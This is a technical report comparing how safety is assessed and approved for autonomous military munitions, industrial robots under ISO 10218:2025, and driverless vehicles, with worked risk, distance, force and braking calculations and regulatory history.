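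| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Suppose the hazard is that the munition dives on a civilian lorry. People could die, so the severity is catastrophic. If engineers estimate that this happens once in 200 flights, the probability is "occasional", which in the standard's suggested numbers means between one in 1,000 and one in 100 over an item's life. Catastrophic severity and occasional probability together make the risk high.

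The standard ranks designing a hazard out above adding safeguards, and safeguards above warnings or training. The engineers cannot remove the hazard without defeating the munition's purpose, so they add a longer tracking period in which a supervisor can cancel the attack. If the estimated rate falls to one in 5,000, the probability is classed as "remote" and the risk as serious. The risk stays serious as the rate falls from one in 1,000 to one in a million, and becomes medium only below that.

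For software, the standard bases the rigour of the work on how bad an accident could be and how much control the software has over it. These two factors give an index from 1, the most demanding, to 5. The standard does not rely on probability alone because software does not wear out, and its past failures are a poor guide to how a new function will behave.

| Software's degree of control | Example in the munition | Index if someone could die |
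|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | It attacks, and nothing can intervene in time | 1 |
| Semi-autonomous | It attacks, but an independent safeguard has time to stop it | 1 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | It proposes an attack that an operator must confirm | 2 |
| Influential | It supplies information that an operator may use | 3 |
| No safety impact | It logs the weather for later study | 5 |

MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, classes software as semi-autonomous if it controls hazardous hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard to intervene. Directive 3000.09 instead uses the term for weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected. The standard sets the required software work by a criticality index. At index 1, the programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2, it can skip the code analysis.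 Software that could cause a death stays at index 1 even if it is semi-autonomous, so giving a human supervisor time to cancel an attack makes a munition safer without reducing the required software work.

Code analysis has limits with a neural network because the network's behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers that no reviewer can read as instructions. A programme could analyse the code thoroughly and still learn little about when the munition will mistake a lorry for a tank. If the programme does not finish the index 1 work, the standard requires it to record the software's contribution to risk as high.

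Under the Pentagon's engineering rules, the level of the remaining risk determines who may accept it. Only the service's most senior acquisition official may accept a high risk. An official in charge of a group of programmes may accept a serious one, and the programme manager may accept a medium or low one. A representative of the users must also agree to any high or serious risk. In our example, the decision moves down one level when the estimate falls from one in 200 to one in 5,000. This gives a programme a reason to prefer the lower estimate, so it is valuable to have the estimate checked independently.

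### A smaller test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation does much of that independent checking, and the office is now far smaller. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the cut in a memo dated May 27, 2025, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). The new limit is 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

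Sources disagree about how large the office was before the cut. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, while a defence official told reporters in 2025 that the whole staff, military included, was 94. The authorised civilian posts listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to only 89 before the cut, but the report shows where the posts went and that some have come back.

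| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Sum | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Hegseth argued that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. His argument has some merit, since the services have their own operational test agencies and GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes.

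GAO also found that it reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. The remaining staff told auditors that they had more programmes to cover, some in fields they did not know well. Breaking Defense reports that one of the gaps in expertise was electronic warfare, which matters for autonomous weapons because enemies will try to jam and deceive them. A halted support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

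Employees who have lost colleagues are not neutral, but the workload figures do not depend on their opinion. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The staff cut does not explain the whole drop, because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of the programmes. The list also covers few of the weapons that the Pentagon buys through its fast-track route for rapid prototyping and fielding. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, counts 15 of roughly 110 in February 2026, even though Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to extend oversight of that route. Staff worried that the services could use the route to avoid some tests.

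In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked Hegseth to reverse the cut. They wrote that the department had produced no analysis to justify it and had carried out none of the 13 recommendations GAO made the previous December (U.S. Senate, 2026).

### What the public can see

NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, could have given the military standard methods for testing AI. The Pentagon, the National Security Agency's director and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, or until about October 3, to develop them, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's summary. In early December there was no obvious public sign of the methods. The agencies may still have finished on time, because the White House reviews the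 methods first and the memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate".

By July 31, 2026, the Pentagon's test office had taken all its unclassified annual reports off its public website because it feared adversaries would use AI to exploit them, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Пентагон закрив доступ до звітів про випробування зброї*. The fear has some basis, since software can now search decades of reports for recurring weaknesses. But the office had already judged these reports fit to publish, and taking them down does not remove existing copies. The Project On Government Oversight has put the annual reports and oversight lists in its own archive.

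Warren and Norcross argue that the law requires an unclassified version. The sentence they quote requires the director to send one to Congress and bars restrictions on sharing it, but it does not require the director to post it online.

The best-known public trials of a named autonomous system are research flights. In a 2020 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, software from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. The software had learned by reinforcement learning, the method that Manual 5000.101 leaves out. It also had perfect information about the opponent's position in the simulation. DARPA and the Air Force then put AI pilots into the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots aboard. The aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA announced them in April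 2024 but did not say who had won.

Results for operational weapons are even scarcer, and outsiders cannot tell what share of them the department classifies. Manual 5000.101 also covers special access programmes, whose existence may be secret.

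## How industrial robots are shown to be safe

Factory robot testing is much less secret than weapons testing. Anyone can buy ISO 10218 and read which protective functions a robot needs, how reliable they have to be and how to check each one. A factory's test records usually stay with the companies involved, but a customer who has read the standard knows which records to ask for.

### Two parts for two companies

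In Part 1, ISO (2025) treats the robot as "partly completed machinery". The maker builds in the protective functions, measures the robot's stopping time and distance, and gives these figures to the customer.

Part 2 of the standard (ISO, 2025) applies to the finished installation, which it calls a robot application. This includes the arm, its gripper, the parts it handles, its program and the surrounding machinery. Suppose an arm lifts gearbox covers from a conveyor and sets them on a bench, where a worker inspects them. The arm's maker cannot know that the covers have sharp rims or that the worker leans over the bench, so the integrator has to account for both.

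The integrator may be the factory itself. Nelson Shea (2025) notes in *Warning! Explicit Content* that many factories buy and assemble the equipment themselves without realising that Part 2 then applies to them.

Both parts assume a workplace closed to the public, where everyone present is a working adult. Their scope excludes household, medical and military robots.

The 2025 edition also avoids the term "collaborative robot", which salespeople use for light arms that work without a fence. According to ISO, only an application can be collaborative. The same arm may be safe to work beside when it carries cardboard boxes but dangerous when it carries sheets of glass.

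### What the 2025 edition changed

Engineers grade the reliability of a safety function by its *performance level*, from a (lowest) to e (highest). The 2011 edition required level d for nearly every safety function, along with an architecture called category 3, in which no single fault can disable the protection. This usually means two independent channels. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the new edition largely replaces this blanket rule with a default level for each function.

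| Safety function | What it does | Default level in Part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stops all hazardous motion when someone presses the button | c |
| Protective stop | Stops the hazardous motion when a safeguard, such as a light curtain, detects a person | d |
| Enabling function | Stops the robot when a person programming it at close range releases a hand-held switch or clenches it | d |
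| Reduced speed | Keeps the robot at or below 250 mm per second | d |

The emergency stop also used to need level d. Its current lower grade makes sense because it is a backup, which helps only if someone notices the danger and presses the button in time. The protective stop has to work whenever a hand crosses the light beams.

Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in the 2011 edition. Nelson Shea, who leads the working group, says much of the revision spells out what careful readers had already inferred, though every robot maker still has gaps to close. The revision adds a "normal stop" for the end of a shift, which halts the robot without dropping its load. It is meant partly to keep people from using the emergency stop as an off switch.

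The edition also sorts robots into two classes. A Class I robot weighs no more than 10 kg and cannot exert more than 50 newtons of force (roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag) or move faster than 250 mm per second, according to Taczała, a product manager at Mitsubishi Electric. The limits apply to the robot's unrestricted performance, so a maker cannot qualify a strong arm by capping its speed in software. Class I robots usually need only level b. All other robots are Class II, including nearly every robot on a production line.

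The cybersecurity requirements are also new. *Updates to ISO 10218-2 & -2:2011* (Nelson Shea, 2022) summarises the final draft as requiring both makers and integrators to assess the threats. If an integrator finds that an attack could cause a safety risk, it has to block unauthorised access to the controls. The Pentagon's directive goes further by requiring repeated tests of whether a weapon withstands attack.

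The two parts have absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification, but Nelson Shea expects it to eventually become a standard of its own, so further changes may follow.

The EU listed both parts of the new edition under its Machinery Directive on September 7, 2026, and only then did the legal presumption in favour of companies that follow the standard cover that edition in Europe. A new Machinery Regulation replaces the directive on January 20, 2027, according to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), so the presumption will last about four and a half months unless the listing carries over. European standards bodies must withdraw the 2011 edition by March 2027, according to ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-2* (2025), the Slovak version of Part 2.

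### From a hazard to a tested safeguard

Showing that an industrial robot is safe starts with two risk assessments, one by the maker for the bare arm and one by the integrator for the whole installation. At the inspection bench, the integrator might list three hazards: the arm could hit the worker's head, drop a cover, or press the worker's fingers between a cover and the bench.

The integrator first tries to remove each hazard by design, as a programme does under the Pentagon's Military Standard 882E. Lowering the bench might keep the arm away from head height, and a gripper that holds on when the power fails prevents the arm from dropping the cover. Trapped fingers are harder to design out, because the arm has to put the cover somewhere. So the integrator adds a light curtain along the edge of the bench as a safeguard, which triggers a protective stop.

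Next, the integrator decides how reliable that stop has to be. Under Part 2, the integrator can accept the default, level d, or justify a different level through a more comprehensive risk assessment, which takes more paperwork. The usual method in machine safety is to assess how badly the machine could hurt someone, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. In ISO 13849-1, the general standard on control systems, serious injury and frequent exposure lead to level d if the worker has a fair chance of avoiding the harm, and to level e otherwise.

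Makers have less freedom, because under the final draft of Part 1 they could not use a risk assessment to justify a level below the listed one. A maker who does not know what the arm will be doing would find it hard to argue that the risk is low.

The integrator then adds up the failure rates of every component the stop depends on, so a very reliable curtain cannot make up for an unreliable stopping circuit. In an invented example, the curtain contributes 0.2 dangerous failures per ten million hours, the safety controller 0.5 and the robot's own stopping circuit 1.8. The total is 2.5 per ten million hours, which is within level d.

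The integrator then verifies the system by checking the wiring and the calculation against the specification, interrupting the beams with a test rod and measuring how long the arm takes to stop. To check the two channels, a technician can disconnect one and see whether the arm still stops and then cannot be restarted.

For validation, the integrator watches the cell at work. If the worker can reach over the curtain to straighten a crooked cover, the protection has failed, even if every component works as designed. Part 2 requires verification and validation of guards, protective devices, the settings of safety functions and the limits on contact with the body. An annex of about 35 pages describes methods for doing this.

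The integrator does all this and then gives the factory a handbook on the cell's intended use and limits.

### What level d leaves out

Level d means between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$ dangerous failures per hour. The higher rate is one failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running. Across 1,000 cells that each run 6,000 hours a year, the protection would fail dangerously between 0.6 and six times a year.

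A dangerous failure leaves the safety function unable to act, but someone gets hurt only if they need the protection before a self-check or a technician finds the fault. The probabilities in Military Standard 882E are for accidents, so they aren't directly comparable with probabilities of dangerous failure.

The 2025 edition lets makers drop category 3 if they can show a failure rate below $4.43 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. A single-channel design could therefore qualify, although Nelson Shea thinks this would be difficult. Markus Winter, a product manager at the automation company KEBA, wonders whether single-channel designs will now spread through robotics. They would be cheaper, but a second channel protects the worker even if the estimated failure rate is wrong.

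The rate mainly describes random hardware failures. It does not include problems such as a misplaced light curtain, a technician entering the wrong payload, or a worker bypassing a sensor to save time. Other clauses of the standard cover some of these problems, but much of the rest depends on validation and on the factory's own discipline.

The rate also does not measure how well the robot does its job. A vision model might mistake a sleeve for a gearbox cover and send the gripper towards it. A level d rating for the protective stop does not measure how often that happens, because the standard allows the task program to make mistakes and relies on a simpler function to stop the arm. A learned controller can therefore steer the arm as long as something else protects the worker. This separation is lost when a learned model is itself the sensor that detects people, and the EU's new machinery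 law has separate rules for that case.

Nelson Shea's 2022 slides show German accident data for 2011 to 2018, when the number of robots was growing fast. Each year, between 72 and 170 robot accidents kept someone off work for at least three days, and there were between zero and two deaths. Shea takes this as a sign that the standards have performed well. The data are consistent with that, but most industrial robots of that period worked behind fences, so the figures are much weaker evidence about the safety of robots that share a bench with people.

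### Keeping a distance

If a factory removes the fence, Part 2 offers several methods of protecting people. In hand-guided control, the worker steers the arm directly. A robot that moves by itself near people relies mainly on speed and separation monitoring, which stops the arm before contact, or on power and force limiting, which allows contact but keeps the force low.

In speed and separation monitoring, a sensor such as a laser scanner tracks people, and the robot must stop if anyone comes closer than a protective distance. ISO/TS 15066 gives that distance as a sum:

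$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The table shows an invented example. The person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the specification's default when the sensor cannot measure walking speed. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react. The arm then needs 0.3 seconds to stop from 1 m/s, or 0.1 seconds from 0.25 m/s.

| Term | Meaning | Arm at 1 m/s | Arm at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops | 0.64 m | 0.32 m |
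| $S_r$ | Distance the robot moves before it starts to brake | 0.10 m | 0.03 m |
| $S_s$ | Distance the robot moves while braking | 0.15 m | 0.01 m |
| $C$ | How far a person can reach into the sensor's field before it detects them | 0.85 m | 0.85 m |
| $Z_d$ | Error in the measured position of the person | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| $Z_r$ | Error in the robot's own position | 0.01 m | 0.01 m |
| $S_p$ | Protective distance | 1.85 m | 1.32 m |

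The largest term in the distance allows for a person's reach and does not depend on the robot. A scanner at ankle height detects legs, so a person leaning forward can put a whole arm into the danger area before the scanner detects them. A sensor that could reliably detect hands would shorten the distance more than better brakes would.

Slowing the arm as someone approaches shortens the protective distance by about half a metre. Many installations slow it in steps, with full speed when nobody is near, a lower speed when someone enters an outer zone and a stop at the protective distance. The method suits large, fast robots because they could not touch a person gently. It doesn't suit our inspection bench, because the worker stands well within 1.32 metres all day and the arm would hardly move.

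### Limiting the force of a blow

Power and force limiting accepts that the arm will sometimes touch the worker. The integrator has to make sure that the contact stays below a limit for whichever part of the body it might hit. For a brief blow to a body part that is free to move away, ISO/TS 15066 turns the force limit into a speed limit:

$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_H} + \frac{1}{m_R}, \qquad m_R = \frac{M}{2} + m_L$$

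Here $v$ is the highest permitted speed of the robot relative to the body part, and $F$ is the greatest force allowed on that part. The stiffness $k$ is the force needed to compress the body part by a given distance. The body part has mass $m_H$, and the robot has effective mass $m_R$, which the specification defines as the load $m_L$, including the gripper, plus half the total mass $M$ of the robot's moving parts. The *reduced mass* $\mu$ combines $m_H$ and $m_R$ into a single mass used to calculate the effect of a collision between them.

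The formula comes from treating the body part as a spring. In the worst case, all the collision energy, $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2$, goes into compressing it. A spring that pushes back with force $F$ has stored $F^2/2k$. Setting these energies equal and solving for $v$ gives the speed limit.

Suppose the arm at the inspection bench has 20 kg of moving parts and carries 5 kg, so its effective mass is 20/2 + 5 = 15 kg. The 2016 specification allows a force of up to 280 N in a brief contact with the hand or chest, twice what it allows for clamping.

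| | Hand | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the body part, $m_H$ | 0.6 kg | 40 kg |
| Stiffness, $k$ | 75 N/mm | 25 N/mm |
| Reduced mass, $\mu$ | 0.58 kg | 10.9 kg |
| Speed limit, $v$ | about 1.35 m/s | about 0.54 m/s |

These constants come from ISO/TS 15066. The 2025 edition has its own annex of contact limits, and an integrator has to use those values to set a real robot's speed.

A robot arm has to move much more slowly near a person's chest than near a hand, even though the chest is softer. A hand is light, so a blow knocks it aside, while the chest barely moves and absorbs the energy. For the same reason, doubling the load to 10 kg lowers the speed limit for the chest to 0.48 m/s but leaves the limit for the hand at about 1.34 m/s.

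An integrator can run the arm at 1.35 m/s where only a worker's hand can reach its path, and slow it where the worker might lean in. These limits apply to the arm's speed relative to the worker's body, so a worker who swings a hand towards the arm at 0.5 m/s uses up more than a third of the 1.35 m/s.

The formula does not cover trapped fingers. When the arm presses a hand against the bench, the hand cannot move away, and the lower clamping limit applies for as long as the pressure lasts. Robot arms usually handle this by sensing the resistance and backing off.

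The standard limits pressure as well as force. A 280 N blow from a padded surface of 4 square centimetres produces 70 N per square centimetre. The same blow from the corner of a gearbox cover, with a contact area of 0.25 square centimetres, produces 1,120 N per square centimetre. An arm sold as safe for shared work may therefore be unsafe when it is holding an object.

Impacts have to be measured because using half the moving mass to estimate them is a rule of thumb, and they also depend on whether the arm is outstretched or folded. The integrator places a gauge at each likely point of contact, with a spring about as stiff as the body part, then runs the robot's real program so that it hits the gauge, and records the force and pressure. A 2020 draft of Part 2, issued in Slovenia by SIST (2021), lists an American guide to such tests among the documents it incorporated, and the published edition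 has an annex on validating force-limited applications.

### Whose pain set the limits

The limits are meant to let a robot touch people without injuring them. Researchers cannot ethically injure volunteers to find out how much pressure causes injury, so they measure the pressure at which contact starts to hurt and assume that injury takes more pressure than that.

*Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014) reported the main study, which the University of Mainz carried out in a research project of the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV). The team measured pain thresholds at 29 points on the bodies of 100 people, three times at each point, by pressing a small probe against the skin. DGUV's research institute designed the instrument.

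The method was fairly safe, causing 16 bruises in 12,047 measurements, or about one in 750. The assumption about injury therefore held in nearly every case, but not all. DGUV concluded that the thresholds are a safe limit for clamping healthy people at the points tested, but that the results do not readily transfer to people who are ill. The safety margin could be much smaller for a worker on blood thinners, for example.

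ISO/TS 15066 set its pressure limits at the 75th percentile of the recorded pain thresholds. Read literally, this means that three quarters of the readings were below the limit, so a robot that meets the specification could still cause most of the volunteers some pain. This does not make the limit dangerous, because bruises were rare.

The Mainz team studied slow pressure, as when a robot traps a hand, but not impacts. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) call most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 preliminary because they rest on unverified data from a literature survey. They tested 112 people with both impacts and pinching, using blunt and semi-sharp surfaces, and propose replacement limits. DGUV agrees with them about the evidence. Its *Pain threshold map* traces the older limits to literature studies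 and scattered laboratory tests.

Korean researchers have run similar experiments. Park, Han and colleagues (2019) struck 90 men at 15 places on the body, three times each, with a collision rig they had built (*Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*). Han, Park and colleagues (2022) pressed on 29 body parts of 40 healthy men and recorded the onset of pain and the most pain they could bear (*Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*). Han, Park and colleagues (2024) tested impacts again and compared the results with the biomechanical limits (*Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*).

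Both of the earlier Korean samples included only men, but a factory can't assume that all its workers are men. Laboratory volunteers also expect the impact, while a worker who doesn't may jerk away and hit something harder.

In the 2025 edition of the standard, the annex on separation distance is normative, meaning that it sets requirements, but the annex on contact limits is informative and only offers guidance.

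### Robots that fall when the power goes

Nearly everything above relies on the robot being safe once it has stopped. An arm bolted to the floor usually is, because its brakes hold it in place when the power is cut.

A humanoid robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its balance. If a protective stop cuts the power mid-stride, the robot topples, possibly onto the person who triggered the stop. Locking the joints does not help, because a rigid robot still falls if its center of mass is not over its feet.

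By a rough calculation, if a robot 1.7 metres tall tips over from its feet like a uniform pole, its top is moving at about 2.6 m/s when it leans 30 degrees from vertical and about 7 m/s when it hits the floor. The arm in the earlier example, with an effective mass of 15 kg, was allowed 0.54 m/s against a person's chest. A full-sized humanoid may weigh several times 15 kg.

The existing standards do not cover balancing robots used in industry. BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), the British edition of Part 1, has a table matching the standard to EU law, which marks the hazards of moving machinery "Not covered". According to the proposal for a new standard, published by ISO, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the one for service robots does not cover industrial sites. Factories were already using balancing robots when ISO received the proposal.

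The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is being drafted for robots that need active control to keep their balance and that, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". It covers both legged and wheeled machines, but only where the public cannot go. This part is for manufacturers, and a second will follow for integrators, as in ISO 10218. According to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which points to completion in mid-2028. Novanta supplies robot components and sits on the working group. By June 2026, the text had reached the committee-draft stage, with wider rounds of comment and voting still ahead.

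Companies are already building safety responses into humanoid robots. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the latest humanoid from Agility Robotics, which drops to its knees when a person comes near. A kneeling robot has less far to fall and a steadier base, so kneeling can make a humanoid safer around people, as braking does for a fixed arm.

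To kneel, a humanoid robot needs power, working motors and a controller that can keep it balanced. Cutting the power to a fixed arm takes only a couple of switches, whose failure rates engineers know well. The humanoid's balance controller, which is often learned, therefore becomes part of the safety function. To claim performance level d for kneeling, the maker has to show that the whole chain, including any learned software, fails dangerously less than once in a million hours.

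Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that safety standards lag behind the technology. Most of the research concerned physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls, and much less dealt with standards. Until ISO 25785-1 is published, a factory that uses a humanoid robot can follow ISO 10218 for the arms, but it has to work out with the maker how far away people should stand in case the robot falls.

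## How automated vehicles are tested and approved

ISO 10218 is written for factories that the public cannot enter. Public roads are open to everyone, so a driverless car has to cope with children, cyclists and drunk drivers who have not been trained to act safely around it. Regulators therefore need evidence of how well the vehicle drives, which is much harder to collect than evidence that a light curtain works. American, European and British authorities approach this differently, and following one hazard through all their rules makes them easier to compare.

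### A pedestrian behind a bus

Suppose a driverless taxi approaches a bus that has stopped on the other side of the road. A passenger who has just got off walks out from behind the bus, 10 metres in front of the taxi. The taxi's sensors cannot see through a bus, so 10 metres is all the warning it gets. The distance it needs to stop is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t$ the time it takes to react and $a$ its rate of braking. With a reaction time of half a second and hard braking at 7 m/s², the taxi can stop within 10 metres only from about 32 km/h or less. At 50 km/h it would hit the pedestrian at about 44 km/h. Even if it reacted instantly, it would still hit at about 26 km/h. Fast reflexes are not enough, then. The taxi has to slow down for the bus before anyone appears.

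On January 23, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. Waymo reported that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation, in part to determine whether the car had been cautious enough for a school at drop-off time. Waymo's comparison starts when the child comes into view, while NHTSA's question also covers the approach, when a driver can do the most to prevent a collision or reduce its force, although 17 mph is already fairly slow.

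### The standards behind the evidence

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, is one of three voluntary standards that engineers rely on when they prepare evidence about hazards. It covers harm caused by faults in a vehicle's electronics. For example, a taxi's main computer might freeze as a pedestrian steps out. Engineers score this hazard for severity (up to 3), exposure, meaning how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would matter (up to 4), and controllability, meaning how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm (up to 3). The scores determine an *automotive safety integrity level* from A to D. The standard uses a table for this, but adding the scores gives the same result: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality control.

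| Frozen computer in | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car with a driver watching the road | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | C |
| A driverless taxi | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |

Removing the driver raises the required safety level because nobody is left to press the brake. For level D, the standard's target for random hardware faults is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, at least ten times stricter than performance level d for a factory robot. To meet this target, manufacturers usually add a second computer that can stop the taxi by itself.

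That second computer doesn't help when everything is working but the bus blocks the taxi's view. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs without a fault, under the name *safety of the intended functionality*. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as the bus itself, low sun, or a life-size photograph of a person in an advertisement on the bus's side, which might make the taxi brake hard when no one is there. They sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. For a known hazard, they can change the design, for example by capping the taxi's speed beside stopped buses or mounting sensors at its front corners to detect people behind an obstacle sooner. They can also exclude the situation from the operational design domain. Unknown hazards are harder to deal with because engineers can only look for them with more simulation and more driving.

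European law uses the same division. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines functional safety in terms of hazards from malfunctions, and "operational safety" in terms of hazards that arise without a fault, such as those caused by a missed detection, fog, or a foreseeable mistake by another road user.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the content of a safety case. It lists many topics that the maker must address or give a reason for leaving out, but it sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular test. It also expects the maker to keep checking the safety case against experience on the road. If a robotaxi's safety case assumes that a pedestrian will appear inside the vehicle's stopping distance once in every 100,000 passes of a stopped bus, and the logs show it happening once in 5,000, the argument is wrong even if nobody has been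 hurt.

HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British engineering consultancy, lists five parts of the finished document: a description of the vehicles and how they operate, the safety analysis, the tests, the company's safety management, and the argument that ties this evidence together. Without the argument, a regulator cannot tell from the test reports whether anything is missing.

### The United States examines after sale

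No federal safety standard tests driving skill, so a manufacturer can self-certify a driverless taxi without any federal official checking how it handles a bus. A rule that NHTSA adopted in 2024 includes a test in which a child dummy runs out from behind parked cars, but it covers automatic emergency braking in new cars generally and tests only how the car reacts to a sudden obstacle. As adopted, the rule requires compliance from September 2029.

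Vehicles without human controls have a different problem, because some of the standards assume a human driver. One requires a foot-operated brake. NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 vehicles per maker a year, for two years at a time, if the maker shows that they are about as safe as vehicles that comply. In 2020, Nuro got the first such exemption for a driverless vehicle, a small delivery van with no seats. In August 2025, the agency gave Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, a different kind of exemption, which lets it demonstrate a vehicle with no steering wheel on public roads.

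These exemptions cover features such as pedals and mirrors. A manufacturer has to show that its vehicle protects people as effectively as one that meets the standards. The agency can attach conditions, but it has no benchmark for judging how well the vehicle drives.

Current federal efforts focus mostly on removing regulatory obstacles. According to Sedgwick (2025), a claims and recall consultancy, the framework that the Transportation Department announced in April 2025 aims to prioritise the safety of vehicles already on public roads, remove unnecessary regulatory barriers and enable commercial deployment. That September, NHTSA announced three rulemakings to adapt the standards for gear selectors, windscreen wipers and defrosters, and lamps to driverless vehicles. In Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill of early 2026, proposed to raise the exemption limit from 2,500 vehicles to 90,000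 and to require makers to have a safety case. The safety case requirement would be the larger change, since no federal rule currently requires companies to write one.

For now, NHTSA's main source of information is its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, first issued in 2021. The order requires named makers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human driver stays responsible. It applies if the system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company cannot avoid a report because its system handed control back a second before impact.

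An amendment that took effect on June 16, 2025 narrowed the order. Serious crashes must now be reported to NHTSA within five days. For cars with Level 2 assistance, a crash no longer has to be reported just because the car needed a tow, according to *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* by Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation. A report is still required if someone died or went to hospital, if the car struck a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user, or if an airbag went off. Consumer Reports wanted the department to strengthen the programme instead. In spring 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on extending and modifying the reporting, and Consumer Reports (2026) responded in May.

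The order produces a list of crashes, so it doesn't show how often a taxi passed a bus too fast when nobody happened to step out.

California comes closest to licensing the software as a driver. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial deployment, and the state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. The department can also take a permit away, as it did in October 2023 after a driverless car from Cruise, then owned mostly by General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet. California police had nobody to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic law until July 2026, when they became able to send the maker a notice.

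### From a braking formula to a safety case

The United Nations forum where governments agree on common vehicle rules started with a narrow case, automated lane keeping on motorways with a driver who must be ready to take over. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, first limited these systems to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023.

It contains the sort of test that suits ordinary type approval. If another car cuts in, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision at that moment is longer than

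$$\frac{v_{rel}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds}$$

where $v_{rel}$ is the difference in speed in metres per second. A car braking at 6 m/s² needs $v_{rel}/12$ seconds' worth of gap to lose that difference, and the 0.35 seconds allows for a delay before the brakes bite. Suppose the automated car is doing 100 km/h and the other car 64 km/h. The difference is 10 m/s, so the system must cope if it has more than about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. A technical service can stage this on a track and record a pass or a fail.

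Regulation 157 also requires the system to avoid a pedestrian crossing in front of it, but the test pedestrian is unobstructed. That is defensible on a motorway, where there should be no pedestrians or bus stops. In a city, buses, vans and hedges can hide pedestrians, and the authority would need a separate formula for each obstruction or combination of them.

The forum's new regulation on automated driving systems covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that it relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria (session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

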